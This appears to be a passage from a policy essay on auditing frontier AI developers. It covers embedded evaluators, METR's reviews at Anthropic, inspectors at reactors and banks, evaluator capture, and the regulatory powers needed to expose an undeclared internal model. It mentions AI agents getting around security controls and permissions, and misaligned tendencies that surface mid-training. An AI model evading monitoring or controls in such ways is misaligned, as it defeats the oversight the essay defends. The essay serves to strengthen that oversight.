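Auditors learn more when a company also shares documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided unredacted drafts and answered further questions with non-public evidence. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have stood up to a developer trying to game the review.

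*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits on four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The audits that Illinois and the White House accord require could fall at almost any level, depending on how much access the auditors have. An auditor who examines only the systems named in her contract will miss any that it leaves out.

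### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators would come much closer to knowing what a company runs internally. Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of them at the think tank GovAI, propose giving outside evaluators the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who assess similar risks or do senior alignment research. The evaluators would usually work in the company's offices. They could attack a live monitoring system, ask its engineers why it failed, and read how the company had handled earlier failures. If they asked for more information, the company would have to provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

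The paper prioritizes three areas of internal use. Evaluators would check whether monitoring covers the important activity, recognizes harmful behaviour and warns a reviewer in time. They would test whether agents can get around security controls and permissions. To assess alignment, they would examine checkpoints throughout training, because a worrying tendency can appear midway and no longer be visible in the finished model. They would also ask whether today's methods are likely to work on the next models.

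The paper works through seven design questions.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring, agent controls, alignment, or other areas | At least the first three |
| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All of them, with access equal to that of comparable employees |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
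| When should assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these beforehand |
| What should become public? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
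| Who should hear serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or the government | A senior employee and then the board, with the government as a later backstop |

Continuous evaluation matters because internal systems change so quickly that findings from a three-week visit are of little use a few months later. Evaluators who stay can also check whether a fix worked.

This arrangement could still miss an undeclared model. The paper suggests protecting trade secrets by limiting evaluators' permissions and keeping them physically apart from operations unrelated to the assessment. A company could then hide a project by claiming it was unrelated. Staff might also move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators can't read. Evaluators would therefore need to see the full inventory and the computing records, even if they couldn't open every project.

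### What has happened in practice

The first embedded assessment was small but useful. In March 2026, METR placed one tester inside Anthropic, where he spent three weeks on part of the company's monitoring. Anthropic fixed one of the gaps he found in less than 24 hours.

METR and Redwood Research then investigated the July incident at OpenAI. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that the on-site work, planned for two days, took six. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and their AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. A government agency would face the same difficulties, so it would need a budget for reading the records as well as a right to see them.

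Anthropic has since moved to a lasting arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had employee-like access and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

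The results so far include more detail about conclusions than about evidence. METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its November assessment of research speed. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted this evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its spring study of four companies, METR reported that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. A regulator with the right to read unredacted reports could examine the missing evidence without publishing anything.

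Other companies have promised more than they have shown. OpenAI's Sam Altman has committed to giving evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

Another reason to make embedded assessments compulsory is that a company that accepts one voluntarily takes on a legal risk that its more secretive rivals avoid. Once an evaluator writes down the company's failings, a court may order the company to hand over the document, as happened to Capital One with a consultant's report on a data breach.

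### Inspectors at reactors and banks

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. Kwon and Casper add that these inspectors can see monitoring data in real time.

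These inspectors work for the government, so a bank or power company can't remove them. Their agencies also know what there is to inspect, because nobody can build a reactor without a licence and a large bank has to record even its riskiest business somewhere in its accounts. Without similar information, an AI regulator could station inspectors at a company and still not know about half of its models.

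Being on site doesn't guarantee independence either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant put off a shutdown for inspection, largely to spare the owner the cost. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

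To limit this danger, agencies rotate inspectors, and some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend similar measures for AI but acknowledge that there may be too few qualified people to rotate. In that case, they suggest that inspectors' colleagues who don't work inside the company could review the findings. Such rules wouldn't have solved the problem at Davis-Besse, where the agency itself gave too much weight to the owner's costs.

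### Capture, leaks and a shortage of staff

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company and too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

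The point about authority is correct, and only a law can fix the problem. Six people are also very few for a company where tens of thousands of agents do research. The charge of dependence is less convincing. METR took no payment for its November assessment, and a captured evaluator would be unlikely to criticize Anthropic's February risk report as METR did. But friendships can affect which questions evaluators ask, and published criticism doesn't show what they left out.

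Evaluators' financial ties to developers may become a bigger problem. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report. An evaluator that builds a large business alongside one developer will be more reluctant to upset that developer. ARI's plan, in which companies pay into a fund that the regulator controls, would weaken this financial tie.

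Companies worry more about leaks, because an evaluator working in the building will overhear things. The usual precautions are company laptops, logs of what evaluators open, and limits on what they can take away. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts who can discuss it even within METR. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that an evaluator with a strict cooling-off period could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately. They also point out that with remote testing, someone who steals an evaluator's login might reach the model over the internet.

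The shortage of skilled people is harder to solve. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the pre-release test in a proposed federal framework would have force only if the government had enough staff, because developers could go ahead once a deadline passed. The institute also suggested that, with only about five frontier companies, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Six evaluators at each of five companies would be 30 people. A government could afford that many, but it would have to compete for them with the companies they would evaluate.

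### The fewest powers that would expose an undeclared model

Risk reports, alignment tests and resident evaluators mostly help a regulator judge models it already knows about. To find one that a company has left out, it could probably manage with four powers:

- to question any company that owns or rents more than a set amount of computing, before deciding whether the law covers it
- to require a signed inventory of internal models, with a serious penalty for leaving one out
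- to obtain detailed computing records from the company and its suppliers
- to send an inspector at short notice who can pick running jobs and stored weights, and ask which entry in the inventory each belongs to.

Giving a regulator the power to question companies solves the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. Such powers aren't unusual in other fields. The US tax authority, for example, can summon records to find out whether somebody owes tax without first proving that they do. The questions could cover only spending, computing and the largest training runs, to keep the burden on companies small.

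Suppose Alder secretly trains a model with 10^26 operations. Suppliers' records show that it has 200,000 chips, but the projects in its inventory account for only 84% of their time. If Alder has instead disguised the run as part of a listed project, the inspector can choose 20 chip-days at random from the quarter and ask to see what each chip was doing. She has about a 97% chance of picking the secret run at least once. She would then need enough skill to recognize that the job didn't match its label, so the agency must employ at least a few people who have trained large models.

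Her chances are much worse if Alder has finished training and runs the model on only 1,000 chips. A sample of 20 chips would catch it about 10% of the time, and she would need to sample about 600 for a 95% chance. Searching the stored weights would help, unless Alder kept them on machines it hadn't declared. To detect use this small, the regulator would depend largely on an insider reporting it, which is a good reason to extend whistleblower protection to everyone who works on the cluster, including contractors.
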